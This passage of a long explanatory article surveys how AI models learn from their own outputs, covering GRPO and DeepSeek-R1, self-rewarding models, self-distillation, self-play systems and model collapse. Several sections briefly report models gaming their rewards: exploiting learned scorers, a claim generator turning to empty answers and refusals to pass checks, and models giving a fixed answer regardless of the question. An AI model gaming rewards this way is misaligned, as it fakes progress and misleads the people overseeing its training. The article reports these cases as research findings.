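- **One answer or many.** Before training, the larger model scored 44.0% when it answered each problem 64 times and the researchers took the commonest answer. After training, a single answer was right 41.9% of the time, close to what the vote had achieved, and a new vote over 64 answers scored 48.8%. As in Hex, the fast player nearly caught up with the slow one, and the slow one also improved.

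Both methods throw wrong answers away. Reinforcement learning can use them as well, by making them less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this in an unusually open account of a large self-training run. For each question the model writes a group of 16 answers, and each answer i receives a reward r. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), gives each answer a weight called its advantage:

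$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards in the group vary. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If four of the sixteen are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is about 3.9, so a rare success counts for more. If all sixteen are right, or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore needs a steady supply of questions that the model gets right only some of the time, which is one reason to let models write their own questions.

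DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero in this way, starting from a base model and using no human-written reasoning. Fixed rules determined the reward by checking whether the final answer matched the key, whether the code passed its tests, and whether the model had put its reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek did not use another model to score the reasoning tasks, because it had seen models learn to exploit such scorers in long training runs. It also left out mathematical proofs because it found their correctness hard to determine.

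At each training step, the model wrote 512 answers to 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, it wrote more than five million answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches, though it had not been shown examples of how to do this.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek built its main model, R1, in stages. People and another DeepSeek model rewrote a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions in a readable style, and these became the first training examples. After a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had the model answer a large set of questions several times each and kept only the correct, readable answers, which gave it about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples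 of writing, translation and other tasks, then ran another fine-tuning stage and a final round of reinforcement learning.

| Version | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 55.8% |
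| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8% | 87.6% |

AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model rates a system's answers to everyday requests above a reference model's. The final R1 was far better than R1-Zero on AlpacaEval but only about two points better on AIME, a mathematics exam. Most of the gain in mathematics had already come from the first long training run, which checked answers against a key. Much of the later work went into making the model's output readable and generally useful.

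R1 is a strong example of a model learning from its own answers, but its training also relied on a good deal of outside material. The reinforcement learning used about 80,000 reasoning questions with checkable answers, most of them written by people. DeepSeek says the web pages in its base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up some of its reasoning from them. Models also helped build some of the checks. For one set of programming problems whose official tests were not public, an earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs that generated test cases. DeepSeek then used correct submissions to remove faulty tests, and incorrect ones to find the tests that caught real errors.

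### When there is no answer key

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts training methods by whether the signal comes from answers the model writes, from its own evaluations or from outside experience. Many methods mix these sources. STaR, for example, trains a model on its own reasoning but checks its answers against an outside key. No answer key can settle whether a letter of condolence is tactful or whether an assistant should refuse a request, so training on such questions has to rely more on the model's own judgment.

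A written standard can guide the model's judgment of its own answers. *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced Anthropic's method, which replaces human labels of harmful answers with a short list of principles, though people still supplied the feedback on helpfulness. The model answers a risky request, uses a principle to criticise its answer and rewrites it, and is then trained on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its preferences supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

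Anthropic hoped that AI could help supervise systems that match or exceed human abilities. It also wanted rules that people could inspect, and that it could change without collecting thousands of new labels. But the model has to interpret a principle such as "avoid harm" in each case, and if it misreads the principle in the same way each time, training strengthens the misreading.

Another approach lets the model grade its own answers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started from Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion weights, and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade. For each new request, the model wrote four answers, graded each one out of five three times, and averaged the scores. The researchers then paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest and trained the model to prefer the first.

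Yuan and colleagues ran two rounds of training on data the model had graded itself. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%. The model also became better at grading, so part of the process that improved the model was itself improving. They nevertheless expected the effect to level off in practice. The higher win rates show that GPT-4 rated the later answers better, but people may not.

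The training produced no gain in mathematics or logical reasoning, and the researchers concluded that it mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had. That fits the filtering arithmetic, since a model that cannot find the error in a proof will give high marks to bad proofs. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) therefore has the model judge individual steps of a mathematical solution. A single step is easier to judge than a whole solution, but the judge is still the model under training, so nothing corrects a mistake it makes in both solving and grading.

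### A teacher that has seen the solution

On-policy self-distillation, which became popular in 2026, returns to STaR's trick of showing the model the answer. One model plays both student and teacher. The student sees only the problem, while the teacher also sees extra information, usually a verified solution (*Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, 2026). The student writes a solution, and at every token the teacher calculates what it would have written next.

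*VASPO* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\left(q_t \,\|\, p_t\right)\right]$$

T is the number of tokens in the student's solution. At token t, p is the student's set of probabilities for the next token, and q is the teacher's, given the same text plus the extra information. D measures how much p and q differ. Training adjusts only θ, the student's weights. Suppose the student has written "so x equals" and gives the correct value a probability of 30%, while the teacher gives it 95%. Training then raises the student's probability for that value.

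In STaR, the model with the hint writes the reasoning and the model without it learns to copy that reasoning. In self-distillation, the model without the hint writes the reasoning, so the corrections apply to its own mistakes. The corrections are also far more detailed than a reward. The mathematics examples in DeepSeek's set of 800,000 average about 6,100 tokens. A verifier would give one verdict on a solution of that length, while a teacher gives a correction at each token. *VASPO* treats the two signals as complementary, because the verdict is tied to whether the answer is right, while the quality of the teacher's corrections is limited by the model giving them.

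A teacher model that is given the answer doesn't have to look for it, so its probabilities may favour going straight to the result even though the student needs to explore and check. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, the same extra information harms models trained to reason at length but helps models trained only to follow instructions. The review ranks information by how much it presupposes the solution. A full worked solution is riskier than partial feedback on an error, because the student may memorise it instead of learning from it.

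Researchers have therefore begun to study which parts of a solution to reveal. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) lists other kinds of extra information, including feedback, an instruction to be concise, and the most common answer among the model's own attempts. A model that uses its most common answer doesn't need an outside one, but if that answer is wrong, nothing outside the model corrects it.

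### Measuring the generation–verification gap

All these methods depend on the generation–verification gap, which *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines through two accuracies. Generation accuracy is the chance that a single answer y to a question x matches the correct answer y*:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{gen}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[\mathbf{1}(y=y^*)\right]$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and 𝔼 denotes an average. For verification accuracy, the model writes n answers and a selection rule f picks one of them:

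$$\text{Acc}_{\text{ver}}(n)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathbf{1}\left(f(x,\{y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(n)}\})=y^*\right)\right]$$

The gap is positive when verification is more accurate than generation. The verification rule f can be a separate judge, the model itself or a simple majority vote. For R1-Zero on AIME, a single answer was right 77.9% of the time and a vote over several answers was right 86.7% of the time, a gap of 8.8 percentage points. Voting works when the wrong answers differ from one another. If a model is right 40% of the time, the right answer easily gets the most votes when the errors are all different, but not when half of the model's attempts make the same error.

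*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* reports a positive gap on three test sets when answers are chosen by majority vote. A model can therefore get some useful training signal from its own votes, without an answer key. *Mind the Gap* (2024) defines the gap for any generator and verifier, including a model that checks itself. It also points out that selection doesn't work if a model always gives the same answer to a question, because there is nothing to choose between.

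The gap between recognising good answers and producing them is less dependable for factual knowledge. Someone who has never heard of a country cannot pick out its capital from a list, and there is no calculation to check. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models on invented facts and found a robust gap, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts during training. An earlier study had found no gap for the model Qwen-2 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Plausibly, a model can neither recognise nor recall a fact it has barely seen, can recognise but not recall one it has half learned, and can do both with one it has seen often. *The Future of Facts* also cites cases from a different kind of task in which models produce good answers more reliably than they recognise them. Training such a model on its own judgments could make it worse.

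The gap can also shrink as the loop succeeds. *The Future of Facts* describes a theory of "sharpening", in which repeated self-improvement brings a model's first answers up to the level of its judgment, after which the model can learn little more from that judgment. Training may weaken the judgment too. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR's focus on accuracy often makes calibration much worse, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. An answer key, by contrast, stays equally accurate throughout training.

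### What laboratories disclose

The research has developed fairly continuously, and Liu and colleagues trace it from STaR through related methods to GRPO and DeepSeek-R1. One of these methods, V-STaR, used the wrong solutions that STaR had discarded to train a model to judge solutions. Chen and colleagues find that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they cannot.

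DeepSeek's account is almost two years old, but it is valuable because outsiders see only what laboratories publish. About three-quarters of the 800,000 examples were reasoning that its own model had written and a filter had approved. A fixed rule could not check some of these, so another DeepSeek model compared them with reference answers. The company also trained several smaller models to imitate R1's reasoning, which improved them. Gwern Branwen suggested that OpenAI similarly used o1 to write training data for its successor, but he was inferring this from outside the company. For most current frontier models, the share of self-written training data is not public.

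DeepSeek also reported using the method cautiously where it had no reliable check. The final round of reinforcement learning for R1 lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used rewards based on a model's estimate of human preferences only in the last 400. It had found that with more steps, the model being trained could start to exploit the scorer. R1-Zero, whose rewards came from fixed rules, had trained for 10,400 steps.

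## Can a model also set its own problems?

A model that learns from its own answers still needs questions, and these become less useful as it improves, because GRPO provides no training signal from a question the model always answers correctly. In self-play, the model supplies its own opponents or problems, whose difficulty can rise with its skill.

### Programs that played themselves

In 1959, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described a checkers program that learned partly by playing against a copy of itself. It scored a position by adding up features such as the number of pieces, each with its own weight. One copy adjusted its weights during play while the other kept them fixed. When the learning copy played better, the fixed copy switched to its weights. Samuel reported that a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it in eight to ten hours of play. Ren and colleagues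 class Samuel's program as a learning system rather than a self-improving one, because its learning algorithm never changed. By that standard, most of the systems in this section are learning systems too.

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, built TD-Gammon, a neural network that estimated the chance of winning from any backgammon position. After each move, training adjusted the previous estimate towards the new one, and at the end of the game it adjusted the last estimate towards the actual result. After about 1.5 million games against itself, the program played nearly as well as the best human players. Backgammon suits this method because the dice often lead to positions that neither side would have chosen. Go has no dice, so a program that always plays the move it rates highest may learn from only a narrow range of games.

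### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, started from random weights and the rules of Go. Its network took a board position as input and produced a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of who would win.

Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations. Each one followed a line of play from the current position, favouring moves that the network rated highly, that had worked well in earlier simulations, or that the search had rarely tried. When the line reached a new position, the network evaluated it, and the search used that value to update its estimate of every move in that line. Good moves gradually received more simulations. The share that each move received, π, was a better guide than p because it reflected consequences that the network's initial ratings had missed.

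The program played both sides to the end of the game, which gave a result z of +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, training then minimised

$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

where a runs over the possible moves. The squared term pulls the network's estimate towards the real result. The other term pulls its move probabilities towards the search's preferences. If the network gave a move 10% and the search spent 60% of its simulations there, the network learns to propose that move more often. The better network then guides the next search, as in the expert iteration used for Hex, and the final score of each game keeps the process honest.

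AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours of training to overtake the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 straight online games against top professionals. The larger network rated 5,185 on the Elo scale with search and 3,055 without it, so the search was still finding better moves than the network alone.

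### What games supply

Go has exact rules, so a program can simulate any line of play. Every game has a clear winner, and practice requires only computing time. Most work has none of these advantages. For example, a lawyer cannot try 1,600 versions of a contract and see which ones hold up in court.

In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) point out a less obvious difference. An opponent in a game can stay challenging only by getting better, whereas someone who sets questions in ordinary language can make them hard by making them confusing.

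SPIN, a 2024 method, brought self-play to language models, with the model's previous version as the opponent and people supplying the problems. The model learns to tell human-written answers from those of its previous version, and shifts towards the human ones. Chen and colleagues note that this process provably converges to the distribution of the human data. Once the two kinds of answer are indistinguishable, the model stops improving, so SPIN cannot take it beyond the people who wrote the examples.

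### A proposer and a solver

A model can write problems as well as solve them. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model act as both proposer and solver, and used the programming language Python to check its work. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The solver then receives part of this material and has to predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. In the last case, Python also tests the program on examples the solver has not seen.

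Before a task enters training, the system runs the proposed program twice in Python and rejects it if it crashes or the two outputs differ. A separate rule excludes some unsafe packages. The proposer's prompt includes a few earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different. The researchers started the process with one program, which returns its input unchanged.

This training raised a 7-billion-weight coding model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it was trained only on programs. Its final overall average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. Larger models gained more: 5.7 points at 3 billion weights, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. But Llama 3.1, a model from a different family, gained only 3.2 points, less than the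 4.5 it gained from another method that used human-selected mathematics problems.

"Zero" refers to the practice problems. The models had already been pretrained on a great deal of human text and code, and some of the gain may come from better use of what they learned from it.

R-Zero applies the idea to mathematics without a tool like Python to check the answers. It trains two separate models, a proposer and a solver, which start as copies of the same base model. The solver answers each proposed problem several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The proposer gets the highest reward when half the answers match the most common one, and no reward when agreement is very high or very low.

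Dineen and colleagues ran five rounds of a modified version in which the solver trained on the proposer's answer instead of the majority's. A model with 4 billion weights improved its average score on six mathematics tests from 30.1% to 38.3%, but one with 8 billion weights improved only from 38.9% to 39.4%.

### How hard should a problem be?

Suppose that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the solver is right with probability p. The variance of the reward is then

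$$\text{Var}(r)=p(1-p)$$

This is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. It falls to 0.09 when p is 10% and to zero when the solver always succeeds or always fails. Variance matters because reinforcement learning works from the difference between each reward and the average. A right answer beats the average by 1−p, and a wrong one falls short by p. The average size of the difference is therefore

$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p)$$

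GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation, which makes their average size 2√(p(1−p)), where p is the solver's success rate. This also peaks at a success rate of 50%, where it equals 1, and falls to 0.6 at 10% and 0.2 at 1%. Problems that the solver gets right half the time therefore give the strongest signal per answer.

A model can still learn the wrong thing from a strong training signal. If a badly worded question has two readings, the solver's answers may split evenly between them, making the question appear to be at the ideal difficulty.

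Absolute Zero seems to break the rule of one half, because its proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. A task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875, while one it gets right four times earns only 0.5. But the solver will often fail a very hard task on every attempt, in which case the proposer earns nothing. With n independent attempts, the proposer's expected reward is

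$$(1-p)-(1-p)^n$$

For eight attempts, this peaks at about 0.65, when the solver's true success rate is about 26%. At a success rate of 5%, it is only 0.29. So this reward also favours problems of medium difficulty, though harder ones than R-Zero's reward does.

### How the problems narrow

Once a proposer finds one kind of problem that earns a high reward, training does little to push it towards other kinds. In their R-Zero runs, Dineen and colleagues found that nearly all of this narrowing happened between the first and second rounds. The proposer kept producing similar questions, even though R-Zero penalises near-duplicates within a batch. Standard measures of repeated wording hardly changed, so they would not have revealed the narrowing on their own.

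By the last round, only 510 of the 8-billion-weight proposer's problems (6.4%) were in the intended range, where the solver's agreement is between 30% and 70%. A separate model judged 465 of them well posed but agreed with the proposer's answer on only 163. By that count, about two-thirds of the proposer's answers were wrong. The solver's answers can disagree because a problem is hard or because it is faulty, and the level of agreement doesn't show which.

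To counter the narrowing, the researchers blocked a random part of the proposer's vocabulary for each batch of problems, so that it could not settle on fixed phrases. Blocking a quarter of the vocabulary raised the 8-billion-weight solver's average from 39.4% to 43.8%. The smaller solver did worse with a quarter blocked but slightly better with 15%. The change increased variety but did not solve the problem of wrong answers. The larger proposer produced twice as many problems with correct answers, but the share of correct answers in the intended range fell from 32% to 23%.

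Proposers can also earn the reward without doing the task. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to write claims that a source document did not support, and a detector to catch them. The generator earned more when the detector usually missed its unsupported claims. It learned to write supported claims instead, which the detector correctly left alone. The researchers added checks that each claim contradicted the document or went beyond it. The generator then began producing empty answers and refusals, which passed the checks because they did not contain the correct answer, so the researchers had to penalize those too.

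### What enters the training set

The two obvious ways to stop this are a filter that keeps bad problems out of the training set and a reward that scores answers more reliably. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the filter and the reward separately in a system like Absolute Zero, using a model with 4 billion weights. The solver had to predict a program's output, and its reward was based either on the real output or on how many of its 16 answers agreed. The filter admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice.

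They repeated the experiment in a very simple programming language in which every valid program has exactly one whole number as its output. These are the accuracies when the proposer's reward also used the real output:

| Filter | Solver's reward | Python | Simple language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| Off | Real output | 0.2% | 50% |
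| Off | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |

With the filter on, the model learned under either reward, but without it the model collapsed on the Python task under both. Training on real outputs did not prevent the collapse, because the training set filled with programs whose output varied from run to run, leaving no stable answer to learn. In the simple language, which rules out such programs, the solver trained on real outputs stayed near its starting accuracy without a filter, while the one trained on agreement got worse.

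Chen and colleagues conclude that collapse is the default when either the filter or the anchoring of the reward fails. In every setting tested, however, the filter alone was enough to prevent collapse. But the filter worked by running each program, so it also brought in information from outside the model. Agreement probably worked as a reward on the filtered tasks because the right answer can be the most common one when the question is clear. On ambiguous tasks, the solver could raise its reward by giving the same wrong answer every time.

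This kind of collapse happened faster when the proposer's reward used real outputs. Pu and colleagues explain that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver to learn to agree with itself. Better information for the proposer does not help if the solver has learned to agree with itself regardless of whether its answers are correct.

Letting even a small share of bad programs through the filter did damage that was easy to miss. When the filter let through 5% of the bad programs, the solver's agreement became much higher than its real accuracy on the training tasks, but its test accuracy barely changed. Test accuracy was still 65% when 20% got through, but only 0.4% when 40% did. Even then, an average that included other kinds of task remained slightly above its starting level.

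A strict filter can prevent training from collapsing without keeping the model improving. With agreement as the reward, fewer than 1% of new proposals entered the training set late in the run. In the run that used real outputs throughout, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from old problems until about step 440, when it stagnated. Relaxing the filter after a stable start made the results worse. The researchers suggest adding problems from outside instead.

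### Building whole environments

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, August 2026) uses outside material to keep its problems varied. It has one model write complete practice environments in Python and then learn to act in them. An environment keeps track of a situation, responds to each action and checks whether the agent has succeeded. A simple example is a word game that gives feedback after each guess. The same format can represent a task that requires using several tools in the right order.

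Companies now spend heavily on such environments, and major laboratories have considered budgets of more than $1 billion a year for them. People can write only a limited number of them, and an agent stops improving once it has learned what it can from a fixed set.

The designer also writes a hint for each environment, and the agent tries the environment with and without it. The designer's reward is the difference between the two results. An easy environment earns little because the agent doesn't need the hint, and an impossible one earns little because the hint doesn't help. Rewarding the designer only for the agent's failures would not distinguish a hard task from a broken one. But a high reward still doesn't prove that the environment teaches anything useful. If the task is to guess a random number and the hint reveals it, the designer earns a high reward even though the agent has nothing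 to learn.

The designer starts from documents sampled from a pretraining collection and keeps a memory of earlier environments. The researchers found both critical to success. With a model of 30 billion weights, SPADE scored 5.3 points higher on average than the best method with fixed environments, across eight tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning. It also raised scores on two tests of tool use by 5.7 and 13.9 points. Because the model did not write these tests, the gains are better evidence than success in its own environments. But they depend on a supply of human documents, so SPADE does not show that a model can keep inventing useful tasks without one.

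### Starting with no human data

The most extreme version of self-play replaces pretraining. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) started with two small networks with random weights. One network, the generator, wrote programs for a universal machine, a simple computer that can in principle carry out any computation. The programs output sequences of bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store text, images and sound. The other network, the learner, tried to predict each next byte. Neither trained on natural data. Noah Goodman, one of STaR's creators, is a co-author.

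Every string of instructions runs, so the generator cannot fail by making a syntax error. Its difficulty is finding useful programs among endless useless ones. The researchers first considered rewarding sequences that were hard to predict, but random bytes are as hard as anything can be and contain nothing to learn. They chose this reward instead, after trying several at small scale:

$$r_i=\left|\left\langle \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(y_i;\theta_e),\ P_e\odot\left(\theta_{\lfloor e/2\rfloor}-\theta_e\right)\right\rangle\right|$$

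Here y is the output of program i and e is the current round. The first part is the gradient, which gives the change in the learner's weights θ that would most affect its error on y. The second part is the change in the weights since the halfway point of training so far, with P rescaling each weight as the training algorithm does. The reward is large when the gradient lies along the same line as that change. It is small for sequences the learner has mastered, which produce almost no gradient, and for random bytes, whose gradient points in no particular direction.

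By round 512, the generator had found a program for the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The researchers found none among 164 million randomly drawn programs. They also trained new learners on programs from different stages of the run, and those trained on later programs were better at predicting real text, sound and images. The generator had therefore improved at producing useful training data as well as at earning its reward.

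The learner's predictions of natural data improved steadily as the researchers used more computing power. They fitted the error L to a curve in the amount of computation C:

$$L(C)=E+AC^{-\alpha}$$

E is the level that the error approaches, A sets the scale, and α sets how fast the error falls. For web text, α was 0.123, so ten times the computation removes about a quarter of the error above E. Published values of α for models trained on text range from 0.048 to 0.099, which means removing about 10% to 20%. These values describe how fast predictions improve, not how good they are. Without natural data, the error levels off at a higher value, because computation alone can't supply facts such as the capital of France.

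The learner picked up general skills. Given enough examples in its input, it could reverse strings and look up paired items almost perfectly without further training. Training on sequences from a hand-designed grammar worked better than self-play for text and code, but self-play did better on images, music and speech.

Practical use is a long way off. The largest networks had fewer than 25 million weights, and the researchers used natural text and DNA to choose the training settings, though not to train the weights. The most likely use is as a stage before ordinary pretraining. In a small test, a network that started from self-play needed 320 million tokens of natural sound recordings to finish training, compared with 496 million for one that started from random weights. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. But most of the self-play network's advantage in accuracy had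 disappeared by the end of training, and the comparison doesn't include the computing power used for self-play.

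## When does training on self-made data make a model worse?

When Pu and colleagues removed the filter, the self-play models collapsed. This illustrates a general worry that a model trained mostly on its own output will pass its errors into the next training set and may get worse as the process repeats. Critics conclude that self-improvement cannot continue without limit. Others reply that these failures come from avoidable choices about data and rewards.

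### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on model-made data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how rare kinds of examples disappear from the model's output first. Later, the output barely resembles the original data and usually varies much less.

When training on self-made data makes a model worse, the main cause is that every training set is a finite sample. Something with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in each example has a 37% chance of being absent from a thousand examples. If it is absent, a model that copies those examples perfectly will never produce it, and later models trained only on that model's output can't learn it. Imperfect training, or a model too simple to represent the data, adds errors.

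Suppose that heights in a population follow a bell curve with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, so that the variance is 100. Measure 60 people and fit a bell curve to the results. Then draw 60 new heights from that curve, fit another curve to them, and repeat. The usual fit takes the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so each new curve is on average a little too narrow:

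$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma^2_{k+1}\right]=\left(1-\tfrac{1}{60}\right)\sigma^2_k,\qquad \left(\tfrac{59}{60}\right)^{40}\approx 0.51$$

Here σ²ₖ is the variance of the curve after k rounds. After 40 rounds, the expected variance has fallen to about 51, a standard deviation of about 7 cm. If the mean stayed at 170 cm, the share of people over 190 cm would fall from about 1 in 44 to 1 in 390. But the mean also drifts, because each fit misplaces it slightly and nothing corrects the error. After 40 rounds, it is typically off by about 7 cm.

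Dividing by 59 instead of 60 corrects the bias but doesn't prevent the collapse. The average variance over many runs then stays at 100, but only because the fitted distribution becomes very wide in a few runs while it narrows in most. For this version of the fit, Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance converges to zero with probability 1.

They also tested a language model with 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated. Later models were worse at predicting the real articles. These models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned a high probability, along with some that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while the fifth-generation model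 wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages.

When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly. These runs also trained for twice as long on each dataset, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the original data.

### Keeping some real data

The bell curve shows why a fixed share of real data helps. Let a share α of each round's n samples be fresh measurements of real people, and let V be the true variance. If the current curve's mean is off by Dₖ, the expected variance of the next curve is

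$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma^2_{k+1}\right]=\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)\left[\alpha V+(1-\alpha)\,\sigma^2_k\right]+\alpha(1-\alpha)D_k^2$$

Sampling still narrows the curve a little each round, but the real measurements pull it back towards V. With six real people among the 60, the expected variance settles at about 92, and the mean is typically off by about 3 cm however many rounds follow.

Developers can also keep their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that most earlier studies replaced the previous dataset with each model's output, whereas in practice data tends to accumulate. They trained small language models on simple children's stories and had each model write a new set of the same size. Later models got worse when the new stories replaced the old ones, but the error stayed the same or fell when the researchers added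 the new stories to the old ones. The larger dataset does not explain this result, because models trained on an equally large set of purely model-written stories still got worse, though more slowly.

The researchers also analysed a simple case in which each model fits a straight-line relationship to data from the model before it. The error after n rounds grows in proportion to one of these sums:

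$$\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n}1=n}_{\text{replace}}\qquad\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i}\approx\log n}_{\text{replace with more}}\qquad\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}<\frac{\pi^2}{6}}_{\text{accumulate}}$$

Only the last sum stays below a fixed limit, about 1.64. In round i, the newest data makes up 1/i of the total, so its errors matter less each round.

The language models in these experiments had at most 125 million weights, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories. In a test with pictures of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared. Keeping old data can stop a model from getting worse, but it gives the model no way to surpass that data.

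*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes accumulating data and regularly adding real data as the two main remedies, and examines how much data is needed. Chen and colleagues conclude that a training loop with no outside information degrades, but that practical systems don't have to run without it. Nobody has yet established the minimum amount of outside information needed to prevent degradation.

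### Rewarding confident mistakes

Most self-improvement loops train the model only on a selection of its answers. But if the model makes the selection itself, it may miss the same kinds of mistakes it makes when answering.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied training in which a model's most common answer counts as correct. Suppose the right answer to a question is 42, and in 16 attempts the model answers 41 twelve times, 42 three times and 40 once. Each 41 gets a reward of 1, and the other answers get 0. Under the GRPO formula given earlier, each 41 then has an advantage of about +0.6 and each 42 about −1.7. Grading with an answer key would have given each 42 about +2.1. Training on the vote therefore makes the wrong answer more common and more likely to win the next vote.

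The harm grows with the model's confidence in a wrong answer. In this example, 15 of the 16 rewards are wrong. If the model had produced 41 seven times, 42 five times and four other answers once each, 12 would have been wrong. When the most common answer is right, all the rewards are right, so the method works well on questions the model already tends to get right.

Tan and colleagues also added artificial errors to accurate rewards in an arithmetic task. Rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones, because it taught the model the mistakes instead of only weakening a useful signal. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) cites an extreme case from Kumar and colleagues, in which models trained for a long time on agreement among their own answers learned to ignore the question and give a fixed answer.

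Tan and colleagues address this problem by having several different models vote and using their disagreements to find confident mistakes. This method performed 6.2% better than the best self-rewarding method they tested and came within 3.6% of training with verified rewards. Because it relies on disagreement, it can't correct mistakes that all the models share.

### Revising without new information

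A model can also keep revising its own answers without improving them, even when no training is involved. DeVilling (2025), in *The Mirror Loop*, asked three small models from 2024 to revise their answers to arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection tasks over ten rounds. The average change in the text, on a scale where 0 means no change, fell from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven, a drop of 55%. On arithmetic and code, where he could check the answers, accuracy stayed level or fell slightly.

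In half the runs, DeVilling added one outside check, such as a calculation or a fact, in the third round. The amount of change then rose by 28%. Chen and colleagues describe this as restoring forward movement, but that is too strong, because more change doesn't mean a better answer and DeVilling reports no gain in accuracy after the check.

A falling rate of change could also mean that a model has nothing left to correct, although the flat accuracy suggests otherwise. Huang and colleagues, whom Chen and colleagues cite, provide more direct evidence. They found that without outside feedback, models largely failed to correct their own reasoning, and that trying could make their answers worse.

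### Collapse under a correct reward

Even a correct reward doesn't guarantee steady progress. Lin trained Qwen-2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, on competitive programming problems. Each program received a reward of 1 if it passed its tests and 0 if it didn't. In one run, the success rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200, though the type of problem and the reward stayed the same. The success rate also rose and then fell in shorter runs with different random seeds and two model sizes.

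Here the score itself collapsed, unlike in reward hacking, where the score stays high while the real work gets worse. Lin thinks training first strengthened useful behaviors the model already had, then narrowed its output to brittle patterns that had happened to earn rewards. That explanation is plausible, but the score's rise and fall alone do not prove it.

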